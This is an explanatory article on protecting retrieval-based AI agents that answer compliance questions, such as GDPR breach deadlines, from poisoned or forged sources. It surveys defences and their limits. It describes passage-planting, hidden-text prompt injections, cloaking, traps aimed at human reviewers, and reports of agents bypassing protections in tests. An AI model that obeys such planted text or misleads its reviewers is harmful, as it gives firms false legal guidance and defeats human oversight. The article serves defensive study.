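Someone who plants new documents chooses their topic deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a firm's index has 1,000 passages, 800 of them attested, and still accepts unsigned pages. An attacker adds five unsigned guides to breach reporting, each one passage long. The attested share falls from 80% to 79.6%, and the bound rises from 2.6% to about 2.7%. But if the system ranks passages by similarity alone and gives the model the top five, the guides can fill all five places when someone asks about breach reporting, and the model then receives none of the attested passages.

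*PoisonedRAG*'s 97% success rate shows how far off the bound could be. If the operator had attested 80% of the clean passages and changed nothing else, the bound would be 19.4%, but the actual success rate would still be 97% because the ranking would be the same.

Ranking by trust helps, but the protection depends on how many attested passages address the question being asked. A planted passage stays out of the top $k$ only if at least $k$ others score higher for that question. A firm could have attestations for 99% of its documents and none for the subject the attacker picks. Gaps are most likely on narrow questions and recent changes.

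Even good coverage may not be enough if honest documents match questions poorly. In the earlier example based on Xian and colleagues' work, the similarity scores were roughly 0.34 for an honest document and 0.71 for a planted one. Halving the planted document's score because it lacks a signature leaves 0.355, which is still slightly higher than the score of an honest document with full trust.

A firm can close this gap by refusing unsigned documents. An outsider then needs a stolen key or an accomplice, and the bound is no longer necessary. The firm can still get a signed copy of Article 33, but it loses many regulators' guidance notes, most terms of service and nearly all suppliers' policies, because they have no signature. A workable compromise is to take binding rules only from signed documents and let the agent use other pages as background, clearly labelled as such.

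### When the person who changes the number can sign

Patil later revised RAGShield to deal with insiders. Patil notes that a signature check gives no protection against someone who holds a valid key, because that person can change a number and sign the result. Defences based on embeddings wouldn't catch the change either, because embeddings represent what a passage is about, and one figure hardly affects that. In the revised paper, raising a US tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the passage's similarity to the original at 0.9998. A forged Article 33 with 96 in place of 72 would probably be just as similar to the original.

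The revised system therefore extracts each figure, records what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single filer, and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the collection. On 2,742 passages from five publications by the IRS, the US tax agency, it detected all 430 altered figures. A filter based on embeddings missed 81.6% of them. The revised system also used real signatures instead of simulated ones.

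The test favoured the system, though. Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two places, as 86 of the 199 kinds of figure in the collection did. A figure that appears only once can't be checked against another copy. When the attacker knew how the system worked, 43 of 139 attempts got through, all with the number written in a form the software didn't recognise, such as in words or as "$15.5K". The false alarm rate was zero, but Patil measured it on general passages that contained no government figures for the system to flag.

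Genuine changes are as hard to tell from forgeries here as they are for a model that relies on its memory. RAGShield addresses this with a calendar of expected updates. US tax amounts, for example, change each January after an announcement in October or November. The Digital Omnibus has no such timetable, so a genuine change to 96 hours would probably trigger an alert. RAGShield's patterns cover dollar amounts, percentages and dates, so they would also need extending to recognise "72 hours".

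### What a valid signature leaves open

An agent can't tell from a signature whether a law is in force. The signed Official Journal edition of the GDPR dates from May 2016. If the EU extends the deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours, that edition will still pass CheckLex, because its text won't have changed. The Uniform Law Commission deliberately defined legal material to include texts "whether or not in effect", since lawyers need old law for old disputes. So an authenticated statute may be one the legislature repealed years ago. A new law can also be authentic before it applies, as the GDPR was for two years.

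Trust scores can make an agent more likely to rely on a repealed rule. If the repealed rule and its replacement are both signed, RAGShield's formula gives them the same trust score, so the one whose wording is closer to the question ranks higher. The agent has to rule out old versions before ranking, using the date each text starts to apply and a record of its amendments.

A signature doesn't establish whom a law covers. A firm that operates only in Britain would identify the wrong authority to notify if it relied on the EU version of GDPR Article 33 instead of the UK version, even if both came from official sources. A signature also doesn't establish whether an exemption applies when that depends on facts about the breach.

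The agent can also misread an authentic file. The Council draft from which text extraction produced "9672 hours" was a genuine PDF from the Council's own site. A signature on it would have been valid, because the strike-through was intact in the PDF and the error arose only during extraction. To catch such errors, the software has to keep the original file and let a person compare the quoted passage with the page.

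Yingyan He found that naming the right version was difficult for the system tested. The benchmark had only two questions about which official document a value belonged to, and the system didn't name the right document for either, in any of the three indexes tested. Though the sample is very small, a compliance officer has to know which document a value comes from. The thesis recommends that every answer state the document, the edition and the commencement date it relies on. For the breach question, the answer would cite the GDPR, the Official Journal of May 4, 2016, and the date the regulation began to apply, May 25, 2018. An employee who has heard about a reform can then see that the answer is based on the original text.

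## How to cross-check sources and limit what the agent can do

Most of what an agent reads about breach reporting is unsigned, as is a supplier's plan that arrives by email. A firm can still compare what a page displays with what the software extracts from it, compare sources with one another, and limit the damage when both checks miss a problem.

### Comparing the page with its extracted text

Software can find hidden text by comparing the text stored in a document's file with the text visible in an image of the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) does this for PDFs and web pages. It extracts the text block by block and looks for wording similar to ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. When it finds a match, it renders that part of the page as an image and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in it. If the suspicious words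 are missing from the OCR result, the tool raises an alarm, because a person probably couldn't have seen them.

The comparison works however the text is hidden, whether with white letters, tiny type, placement off the page or fonts that draw every letter as a blank. PhantomLint caught the hidden prompt in all 26 documents that Murray made for the test and in all 113 real ones, mostly CVs and academic papers. It flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, and all three were false alarms (about 0.09%). Checking a paper took 68 seconds on average on a 2021 laptop.

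The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases known from hidden prompts, so the test was unlikely to include documents with unusual wording. The conference's organisers had also reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The papers' authors may have removed the prompts before the scan, or the tool may have missed them.

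The phrase list is the tool's main weakness for compliance checks. If a supplier's plan contains an invisible line promising notice within 72 hours, that line resembles none of the ten phrases, so the tool would never compare that part of the page with its picture. A scanned policy that displays 72 hours but has 96 in its text layer would pass for the same reason, and also because the comparison ignores numbers.

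A firm could reverse the order by having its software take the few passages that decide the verdict, render only those, and compare every word and number with the extracted text. OCR errors would probably cause more false alarms than Murray found, but a person would have only a few passages to check. This method still can't detect a false rule that is visible on the page. It also can't detect a site that serves agents a different page, because the picture and the text would both come from the hostile copy.

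### Answering from each passage separately

To catch a false deadline stated in visible text, the agent has to compare it with other sources. A model can do this by reading all the passages together, but then one hostile passage can include a command to ignore the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that avoids this. In its basic form, RobustRAG asks the model the same question once for each passage and then combines the answers. A command to ignore the other passages has no effect because the model sees only one passage at a time.

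Suppose the agent retrieves five passages about breach reporting and takes the most common answer. Each cell below gives the votes for 72 hours, then the votes for 96 hours.

| False passages | Every honest passage gives 72 | One honest passage gives no deadline | The model misreads one honest passage as 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | 4–0 | 4–1 |
| 1 | 4–1 | 3–1 | 3–2 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 | 2–3 |
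| 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–4 |

A majority vote over five passages can withstand at most two false ones. The last column is realistic because a passage from a news report on the pending reform can read like current law. The model is more likely to make this mistake when it reads each passage in isolation, because it can't use the others to correct it. If an attacker supplies all five passages, as Zou and colleagues did with *PoisonedRAG*, the vote is 5–0 for the false answer.

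The method's advantage is that its protection can be proved. Someone who plants $k'$ passages can add at most $k'$ votes to the wrong answer. If $V_{72}$ and $V_{96}$ are the votes from the honest passages alone, the result is safe whenever

$$V_{72}-V_{96} > k'.$$

With two false passages and three honest ones that all give 72, the lead is 3, which is more than 2. If the model misreads one of the three, the honest votes split 2–1 and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof holds whatever the false passages contain, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. This matters because published defences have often weakened against attackers who adapt to them, a problem *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) still describes in its review of RAG defences.

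Free-text answers are harder to count, since "72 hours" and "three days" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without access to the passages. With the default settings for short questions, a keyword must appear in at least two answers when there are ten, but in only one when there are five. In the breach example, a single planted "96 hours" would be kept, so a firm that retrieves five passages would need a stricter cutoff.

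Xiang and colleagues tested the system with ten passages, one of them hostile. On short news questions without an attack, a small Mistral model using keywords answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The guarantee covered only 38% of the questions. In tests with actual attacks, the system cut the attack success rate from 37–100% to at most 15%. It did worse on long answers, because keywords lose information. The same model's score for writing biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Depending on the version and the task, answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

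*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reduced this loss by keeping whole passages. It also starts with one answer per passage. A second model then checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups tie for largest, it picks the one with higher search ranks. The main model reads the passages in that group together and writes the final answer.

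These are the results for GPT-4o mini with ten passages. In the attack tests, one of the ten contained an injected instruction. The first three columns give accuracy on Natural Questions, and the last two give scores out of 100 for biographies.

| System | Questions, no attack | Questions, first passage hostile | Questions, last passage hostile | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, last passage hostile |
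|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lowered scores by less than one point on either task, while RobustRAG lowered them by about six points on questions and 20 on biographies. In simulations where the contradiction checker made mistakes, ReliabilityRAG still kept hostile passages out as long as no more than about three of 10 passages, or seven of 20, were hostile.

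The method relies on hostile answers contradicting honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that they will, because an attacker wants an answer that the honest pages wouldn't produce. But a guide can give the correct 72 hours and add an instruction to recommend a certain consultancy. This doesn't contradict the honest answers, so the guide could stay in the group, and the main model would read the instruction in full. RobustRAG's keyword version should do better, since it would drop a consultancy that appeared in only one answer out of ten.

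### When agreement is weak evidence

A majority is informative only if the sources make their mistakes separately. Suppose each of five pages has a 20% chance of giving the wrong deadline, and the wrong pages all give the same one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three pages are wrong is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.2^{i}\,0.8^{5-i}\approx 0.058,$$

or about 6%. If four of the pages copied the fifth, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance of a wrong majority is 20%. The four copies add nothing.

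Web pages often copy the same source. Software vendors paste Article 33 from the same official text, and news sites rewrite the same press release. If the EU adopts the 96-hour deadline, old copies could outnumber the first page to report the change, and an agent that follows the majority would get the deadline wrong. An attacker can also create the copies deliberately, as in the Reddit hoax about the US president.

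An agent should therefore count origins instead of pages. Pages with the same owner, nearly identical wording or the same odd mistake should count as one source. This catches simple copying, but an attacker can have a model rewrite a false guide in 20 ways and publish the versions on sites that look unrelated.

Following each claim back to its source is more reliable. A page that gives a deadline of 96 hours "since the reform" should cite the law that changed it. If its link leads to the Council's press release, the agent will find a negotiating position rather than a law. If the page cites nothing, its agreement with other pages that also cite nothing is very weak evidence.

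In law, one text can outweigh any number of independent sources. Suppose the EU has adopted the 96-hour deadline and the agent retrieves the amended Article 33 along with four older commentaries that give 72 hours. A simple vote would choose 72 hours, four to one. ReliabilityRAG would also choose the commentaries, even if Article 33 came first in the search results, because it uses rank only to break ties.

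Giving the official text extra weight only raises the number of commentaries needed to outvote it. If Article 33 counts as ten votes, 11 commentaries can still outvote it. ReliabilityRAG's second version, for large sets of passages, draws repeated samples and favours passages with higher weights, but enough commentaries could still outweigh the official text.

The agent should rank sources by authority rather than count how many agree. It should first look for the binding text in force, which signatures and trust tiers can help it identify, and take the deadline from there. Checking that a source is official isn't enough, because the Council's negotiating text comes from an EU institution but doesn't bind any firm. For a website's terms of service, the agent should use the site's own current copy, even if other sites agree on a different version.

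Commentaries are still useful within that order. Article 33 doesn't define "undue delay", so an agent can reasonably compare what several law firms say about it. Commentaries that contradict the official copy can also be a sign that the law has changed. If several recent pages give 96 hours and the official copy gives 72, the agent should look for an amendment before it answers.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to a passage

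A firm may discover an error only later, for instance when a lawyer notices a reminder set for the wrong day. Someone then has to find out which of perhaps 50 passages caused it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much each earlier token influences the next one.

Most tokens in a passage carry little useful signal, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest attention weights in each passage. When several planted passages support the same answer, they split the model's attention, so each looks less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and combines the scores.

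In the main test of source poisoning, each question had 50 retrieved passages and five texts that an attacker had planted using *PoisonedRAG*'s method. AttnTrace took six to nine seconds to flag five texts per question as suspect, and 89% to 96% of those were planted, depending on the collection. TracLLM, the most accurate earlier method in the comparison, was right 78% to 89% of the time and took 96 to 144 seconds.

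AttnTrace always flags a fixed number of texts, so some of them may be legitimate. When the researchers planted only three malicious texts per question, at least two of the five flagged texts had to be legitimate. Removing all five still cut the attack success rate from 49% to 4%. A firm that wants to keep its legitimate sources should read the flagged texts before deleting them.

Companies such as OpenAI don't give customers access to their models' attention weights. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, process the same passages together with the closed model's answer, and used Llama's attention weights instead. For answers from GPT-5, removing the suspect passages reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 4%.

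Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, tries to find the exact words that caused a wrong answer. It saves the full prompt behind every answer. When someone reports a wrong answer, it looks for that answer's words in the retrieved passages, blanks them out and runs the model again. If the answer doesn't change, it blanks out whole passages one at a time to find the most influential one, then narrows the search to a sentence and a phrase. The method requires only the ability to query the model.

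RAGCharacter averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack, where 1 means a perfect match with the planted words. In the breach example, it would find "96 hours" in the hostile guide, blank it out and check whether the model's answer changed to 72 hours. It would be much less useful if a forged copy of Article 33 left out the exemption for low-risk breaches, because there would be no planted words to blank out.

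Neither method can show that an answer is wrong, because both would trace a correct answer to the genuine passages behind it. They also need the text the model received, so the firm has to save each page when the agent fetches it.

Once the firm has found the passage, it can remove the page and everything its software derived from it, then recheck other answers that used the same page. It should also look for related pages. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 describe attacks on more than a fixed set of questions or records, such as attacks on every future question about a topic. Only two of the 56 defence papers address attacks that broad.

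Tracing can also help before anyone reports an error. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the prompt injection detector DataSentinel flagged every long clean context, which made it useless. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace identified as most influential, it flagged 6% of the clean cases and missed 0% to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type. An agent could run this check after drafting an answer and before acting on it.

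### Separating the reader from the controls

Some attacks will get past all these checks, so a firm also has to limit what a deceived agent can do. The simplest way is to withhold tools. An agent that answers questions about the law has to search and read, but it doesn't need the firm's email account or access to the authority's reporting portal.

If the agent does have to act, its developer can divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. The planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted pages, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The reading model extracts the values the program needs, such as a deadline, and has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the operator's rules before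 each action.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to look up the deadline and set a reminder. The program searches, gets a number of hours from the reading model, adds it to the time of discovery and creates a calendar entry. A hostile guide contains an instruction for AI systems to notify the authority immediately. Even if this instruction completely deceives the reading model, the program won't notify the authority, because it has no step for doing so and the reading model can't add one.

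Suppose the employee asks the agent to file the notification an hour before the deadline. The firm became aware of the breach on Monday at 9 a.m., so the legal deadline is Thursday at 9 a.m. The hostile guide gives 96 hours, the reading model returns 96, and the program files on Friday at 8 a.m. Unless a person who has to approve the filing notices the error, the notification is 23 hours late, even though the employee authorised every step.

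A stricter format for the reading model's output doesn't keep out false information. If the program accepts only a whole number of hours, it will reject a command to email the customer list but accept a wrong number such as 96. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit in their design, which doesn't protect against attacks that only falsify what a text says.

CaMeL records where values came from, which can partly fix this problem. The firm could require the deadline to come from EUR-Lex, and the software would reject the number from the guide. It would still accept a number that the reading model had misread on EUR-Lex, or one from an outdated version of the law.

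The separation also makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email, banking and booking travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Those figures are from 2025, and the gap may differ with current models. The design is especially awkward for tasks in which the next step depends on what a page says. If an employee asks the agent to follow whatever procedure the regulator describes, the planning model has to write the steps without having read the procedure.

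### Checking actions against a written policy

An action that the employee requested can still break the firm's own rules, for example if nobody has confirmed the facts of the breach before the agent files. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a second model between the agent and its tools to catch such cases. Whenever the agent tries to make a change, such as cancelling a booking, this checker reads the conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that type of action. It then either allows the action or blocks it with an explanation of what is missing, so that the agent can, for instance, get the customer's confirmation and try again.

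In the main test, agents attempted 50 simulated airline tasks four times each, and a task counted as a success only if the agent completed it every time. PolicyGuard raised the score from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-5.4 instead reviewed its own actions with the same policy and checklist, it scored only 50%.

In 24 of the tasks, the correct response was to refuse a request that broke the policy. With PolicyGuard, all three agents did so in every trial. GPT-5.4's entire improvement came from these refusals, since it reliably completed only five of the 26 legitimate tasks with or without the checker. The gains were much smaller for retail and telecom tasks, at about one percentage point each.

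False claims of authority weakened the protection somewhat. When the simulated customer claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the number of tasks that GPT-5.4 refused every time fell from 24 to 21. When a note in the tools' output described the request as already approved, the number fell to 22. Both results are better than the 18 tasks the agent refused every time when it had no checker and faced no attack.

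Kang and colleagues say that legal policies would need separate testing. They also didn't test a false policy, but nothing in their design checks whether the policy is genuine. If someone changed the notification deadline in the firm's breach procedure from 72 to 96 hours, the checker would approve a notification at hour 95. If the forged procedure also required a consultancy to sign off first, the checker would block a legally required notification at hour 70 without that sign-off.

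The checker may also rely too much on web content. One version of its prompt instructs it to rely on values confirmed by tools rather than on what the user claims. That makes sense when the tool is the airline's own database, but a retrieval agent also uses a tool to fetch web pages, which may be hostile. The checker runs only when the agent tries to change something, so if the agent just tells an employee that the firm has 96 hours, PolicyGuard doesn't check the answer.

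## What human review catches, and who answers for errors

When an agent only answers a question, the reader is the last safeguard, and the errors they can catch depend on which sources they open.

### Three ways to check an answer

A reviewer can read the agent's summary, open the page it cites, or find the official text independently. For the breach question, the independent check is to open EUR-Lex from a saved bookmark, read Article 33 and look for later amendments. Following the agent's link to the law isn't independent, because a deceived agent may link to a lookalike site.

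The table assumes a careful reviewer who doesn't know the deadline by heart.

| Attack | Reading the summary | Opening the cited page | Opening the official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page instructs the agent to recommend a consultancy | Misses it unless the advice looks out of place | Catches it only if the instruction is visible | Confirms the deadline but doesn't test the recommendation |
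| A guide gives a false 96-hour deadline | Misses it | Misses it, because the page gives 96 too | Catches it |
| A supplier's plan contains text meant to get it approved | Usually misses it | Catches visible text, if the reviewer opens the plan | Catches a wrong rule but not a wrong reading of the plan |

The summary is the weakest check because the model writes it from the same context that contains the attacker's text. It doesn't show which sentences were visible to a person on the page. Reviewers can't rely on its tone either, because in Yingyan He's test on building regulations, the answers were almost as assertive under attack as before.

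Hidden text and cloaking also weaken the second check, because the reviewer may not see the same text on the page that the agent read. The reviewer can still notice a false deadline if the agent's output doesn't match the page, but a planted instruction may leave the reviewer with nothing to correct.

Hidden facts are easier to catch than hidden instructions, provided the reviewer checks that each fact is visible on the page. If the agent passes a supplier's plan because of an invisible promise, the reviewer won't find that promise by reading the page. The agent should therefore give an exact quotation and page number for every fact that decides the verdict. The reviewer should look for the quotation by eye, because a PDF viewer's search box also searches invisible text. The search would highlight a blank patch of the page, which the reviewer could easily mistake for a display fault.

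Only the independent check reliably catches a false rule. It takes the longest and requires someone who can tell a law in force from a proposal or an old edition. For the supplier's plan, this check is not enough, because the reviewer also has to read the plan.

Human reviewers miss things even when there is no attacker. Erste Bank's reviewers, for example, missed some policy exceptions. A firm that adds human review shouldn't assume that the reviewer's verdict is correct.

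### When the attack is aimed at the reviewer

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, sorts attacks on web agents into six classes. Five target the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, or dealings with other agents. The sixth, "human-in-the-loop traps", targets the person supervising the agent.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI* describes three ways a hijacked agent could get past its human supervisor. It could cause approval fatigue by producing so much output that the supervisor stops paying attention. It could write misleading summaries that sound technical. Or it could exploit automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* gives an example in which an invisible injection gets the agent to pass on ransomware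 commands as instructions for fixing a problem.

In that example the person runs the commands, so withholding tools from the agent doesn't prevent the damage. A compliance agent with no access to email could still advise an employee who has it to send the list of affected customers to a "breach registration service".

Little evidence shows how often attacks on reviewers succeed. The DeepMind researchers call this class of attack largely unexplored, and many of their six classes have no standard benchmark. One co-author, Franklin, wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but a proof of concept shows only that an attack can work. A firm therefore can't look up a success rate for attacks on reviewers as it can for attacks on models.

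An organization can't judge its reviewers by how often they approve the agent's answers. If 99% of the answers are right, someone who approves all of them unread makes the correct decision 99% of the time. A high approval rate could mean that the agent is good, that the reviewer has stopped reading, or both. Long runs of correct answers also give the reviewer less and less reason to look closely.

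Planting known errors is a better test of human review. Suppose a firm adds 20 wrong answers to a reviewer's queue over several months and the reviewer catches 12. The catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The planted answers should include false rules and rigged documents as well as obvious mistakes, and the software has to withdraw them before anyone acts on them.

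The order in which a reviewer reads the agent's answer and the law probably matters too. A reviewer who sees "96 hours" first may read the law looking for confirmation. For the most important questions, the reviewer can write down the deadline from the official text before opening the agent's answer. This takes longer, but it keeps the agent's answer from influencing the reading.

### The survey on fines

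Compliance teams that don't check their AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026), published in November in the trade publication Compliance Week. The finding appears to come from an Enhesa survey, *The state of AI in regulatory compliance*, which gives the same comparison.

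EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) describes an Enhesa survey of 273 senior decision makers in compliance, risk, legal, sustainability, and environment, health and safety, all at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees. Of the teams that skipped verification entirely, 37% reported a fine, compared with 13% of the others. Forty percent of teams acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance "always or often" without expert review, and 56% reported a bad outcome linked to unverified or incorrect AI output.

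In a press release, Enhesa (2026) calls itself the global leader in "regulatory intelligence." A company in that business gains if customers conclude that unchecked AI is expensive. The numbers could still be right, but this interest is a reason to look closely at what they measure.

The comparison doesn't show that skipping checks caused the fines. An understaffed compliance team may skip checks and also miss deadlines that have nothing to do with AI. An invented example shows how this could produce the entire gap. Suppose understaffed teams have a 45% chance of a fine and well-staffed ones 10%, whether or not they check AI output. If 77% of the teams that skip checks are understaffed, but only 9% of those that check, the fine rates are 37% and 13%.

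The example works only if staffing differs very greatly between the two groups, so a single hidden factor such as this may well explain only part of the gap, but several could act together. For instance, heavily regulated industries face more inspections and also have more regulatory changes to track, which gives them a reason to rely on AI.

Timing could distort the result in the other direction, making checking look less useful than it is. A company may have introduced checks after it was fined, but it would still count as a checking team with a fine.

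The precision of the 37% figure also depends on how many teams skipped verification entirely, a narrower group than the 40% who often act without expert review. If there were only 30 such teams, 37% would mean 11 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 56%.

The survey is therefore better evidence that unreviewed use is common than of how much review would save. It also doesn't separate attacks from honest errors, so a fine for relying on an outdated page would count the same as a fine for relying on a poisoned one.

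### A review budget

Most firms can't check every answer against the official text, so they have to choose which ones to check. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An agent gives 1,000 answers a month, and attackers have misled it in ten of them. The firm can have someone skim every summary, which takes one minute each and catches 10% of these errors. Or it can fully check the 100 most consequential answers, opening the official text and any document under review. Each check takes 20 minutes, and the checks catch 90% of these errors in the answers they cover.

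| | Quick look at all 1,000 | Full check of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Errors caught if one of the ten is in the top 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Errors caught if six of the ten are in the top 100 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

If the misled answers are spread at random, the top 100 will contain one on average, and the quick look catches slightly more errors than the full check in half the time. If attackers focus on questions where a wrong answer benefits them, the full check catches over five times as many errors as the quick look. A supplier who rigs a plan to win a contract would do this, but someone who publishes a false guide to attract visitors may not care which answers it affects.

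The quick look also raises false alarms, which take time to resolve. If the reviewer wrongly questions 2% of the 990 sound answers, that adds about 20 full checks. Together they take 6.6 hours, bringing the total to about 23 hours.

Counting errors also treats them all as equal. Suppose an error in the top 100 costs €50,000 and any other error €500. With the misled answers spread at random, the quick look prevents an average loss of €5,450 a month:

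$$0.1\times(1\times 50{,}000+9\times 500)=5{,}450.$$

The full check prevents 0.9 × €50,000, or €45,000, in losses, even though it catches slightly fewer errors. So for this firm the full check is the better use of time in both cases.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 10% catch rate. A reviewer who knows the subject well might spot 40% of misled answers from the summary alone. The quick look would then catch four of the ten errors, and the full check would catch more only if at least five were in the top 100. The firm can plant errors to measure its actual catch rate and use that instead of the 10%.

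The firm also has to decide which answers are most consequential. If the agent ranks its own answers, an attacker who has deceived it may also get a false answer marked as routine. Fixed rules based on the question and the proposed action are safer. One rule might require a full check of every answer that advises against reporting a breach, since nobody outside the firm is likely to notice a missing notification.

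A small random sample of the other 900 answers would rarely catch an attack. If four of the 900 are wrong because of an attack, fully checking 20 at random takes nearly seven hours and has only about an 8% chance of catching any of the four. Such a sample is mainly useful for revealing more widespread problems, such as an extraction fault that affects a tenth of all answers.

Catching one error can lead the firm to the others if they share a cause. Suppose a single hostile page caused all ten wrong answers, and the firm can look up every answer that used that page. It then needs to catch only one. The full check has a 90% chance of doing so even if only one of the ten is in the top 100. The quick look has a 65% chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) if the reviewer's chances of spotting each error are independent. They probably aren't, because someone who accepts a false deadline once is likely to accept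 it again.

### Who answers when the agent is misled

The DeepMind researchers see an "accountability gap" in the law. If a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, it isn't clear whether the agent's operator, the model's provider or the owner of the hostile website should answer for it.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has taken a firmer position on data protection. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, it holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of any agentic AI they develop, deploy or build into their own systems. The ICO writes that agents are not legal entities and people should not treat them as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. The report isn't formal guidance, as JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out.

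The ICO repeated the point on October 8, 2026. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) calls the announcement a strong warning to companies.

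The regulator had still only issued a warning. It had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute after reports of agents bypassing protections in tests. Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that the regulator had not found anyone in breach or imposed a penalty. It also opened a six-week call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code. More detailed rules may follow, since the call closed on November 20, according to Heaton (2026) in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

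Suppose a British firm's agent reads a hostile guide and gives the deadline as 96 hours, and the firm reports a serious data breach after 90 hours. Article 33 of the UK GDPR, like the EU version, sets a limit of 72 hours, so the firm is late and has to give reasons. The hostile guide explains the delay, but the firm is still responsible for reporting on time, not the guide's author or the company that built the agent. Depending on the contract, the firm may have a claim against its software vendor, but that doesn't change its duty to the regulator.

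A firm's precautions can still affect the outcome. When authorities decide on a fine under the GDPR, they consider whether the infringement was negligent and what technical and organisational measures the firm had taken. A firm is in a better position if it can show it checked the deadline against an official source, and how the attack got past that check, than if it copied the agent's answer straight into a calendar.

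The EU AI Act adds a duty of human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months.

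The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Those uses include screening job applicants and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, so an agent that screens resumes would normally be covered. An agent that looks up a breach deadline probably wouldn't be, and neither would Erste Bank's prototype, which checks loans to companies. The firms using these two agents still have to meet the GDPR deadline or follow the lending policy.

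### Records that let a firm reconstruct a verdict

The ethics and compliance company Ethisphere argues that the duties in Article 26 call for evidence of oversight rather than a written policy. In its survey of 134 organisations in June and July 2026, 85% had a written AI policy, but only 32% monitored or audited their use of AI tools and 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work. Most expected a person to review AI output before anyone used it. Without a record, an organisation can't show that the review took place. Ethisphere recommends logging reviews, sampling them and making them reportable.

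To explain a wrong deadline, the firm needs more than a log entry that reads "approved by compliance." It needs the employee's question, the developer's standing instructions, the search queries and the list of results. For every page the agent fetched, it needs the server's original response with the address, the time and a hash, plus an image of the page as a browser would have drawn it. The same record should include the extracted text, the passages the software selected, the complete context, the model's name and version, the answer, and any actions the agent took.

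The record should cover the review in the same detail, including the reviewer's name, which documents they opened, what they decided and when. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewer did a full check or only glanced at the summary.

The firm can find where a false 96-hour deadline came from by comparing the records from each stage. The table assumes the deadline in force is 72 hours.

| Image of the saved page | Extracted text | Agent's answer | Where to look first |
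|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 96 | 96 | The page is false, or describes a proposal |
| 72 | 96 | 96 | Hidden text, or an extraction error |
| 72 | 72 | 96 | The model misread the text, or another passage influenced it |
| 72 | 72 | 72 | The agent was right, and the error came later, such as in the calendar entry |

If the saved page gives 96 hours and the live page gives 72, the site may have corrected an error, or it may be serving agents a different version. Fetching the page again as both a browser and an agent can help distinguish the two, though a careful attacker may have removed the hostile version by then.

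Running the question again can't replace saving the original answer, because search results change and the vendor may have updated the model. Even if the agent answers correctly today, the employee may have read a different answer last month.

The agent should not be able to edit or delete earlier log entries, or a successful attacker could use it to remove traces of the attack. Questions about a breach may contain personal data, so the firm has to limit who can read the log and decide how long to keep it. Under Article 33, the firm has to document the breach itself in any case, including the facts, the effects and what it did in response.

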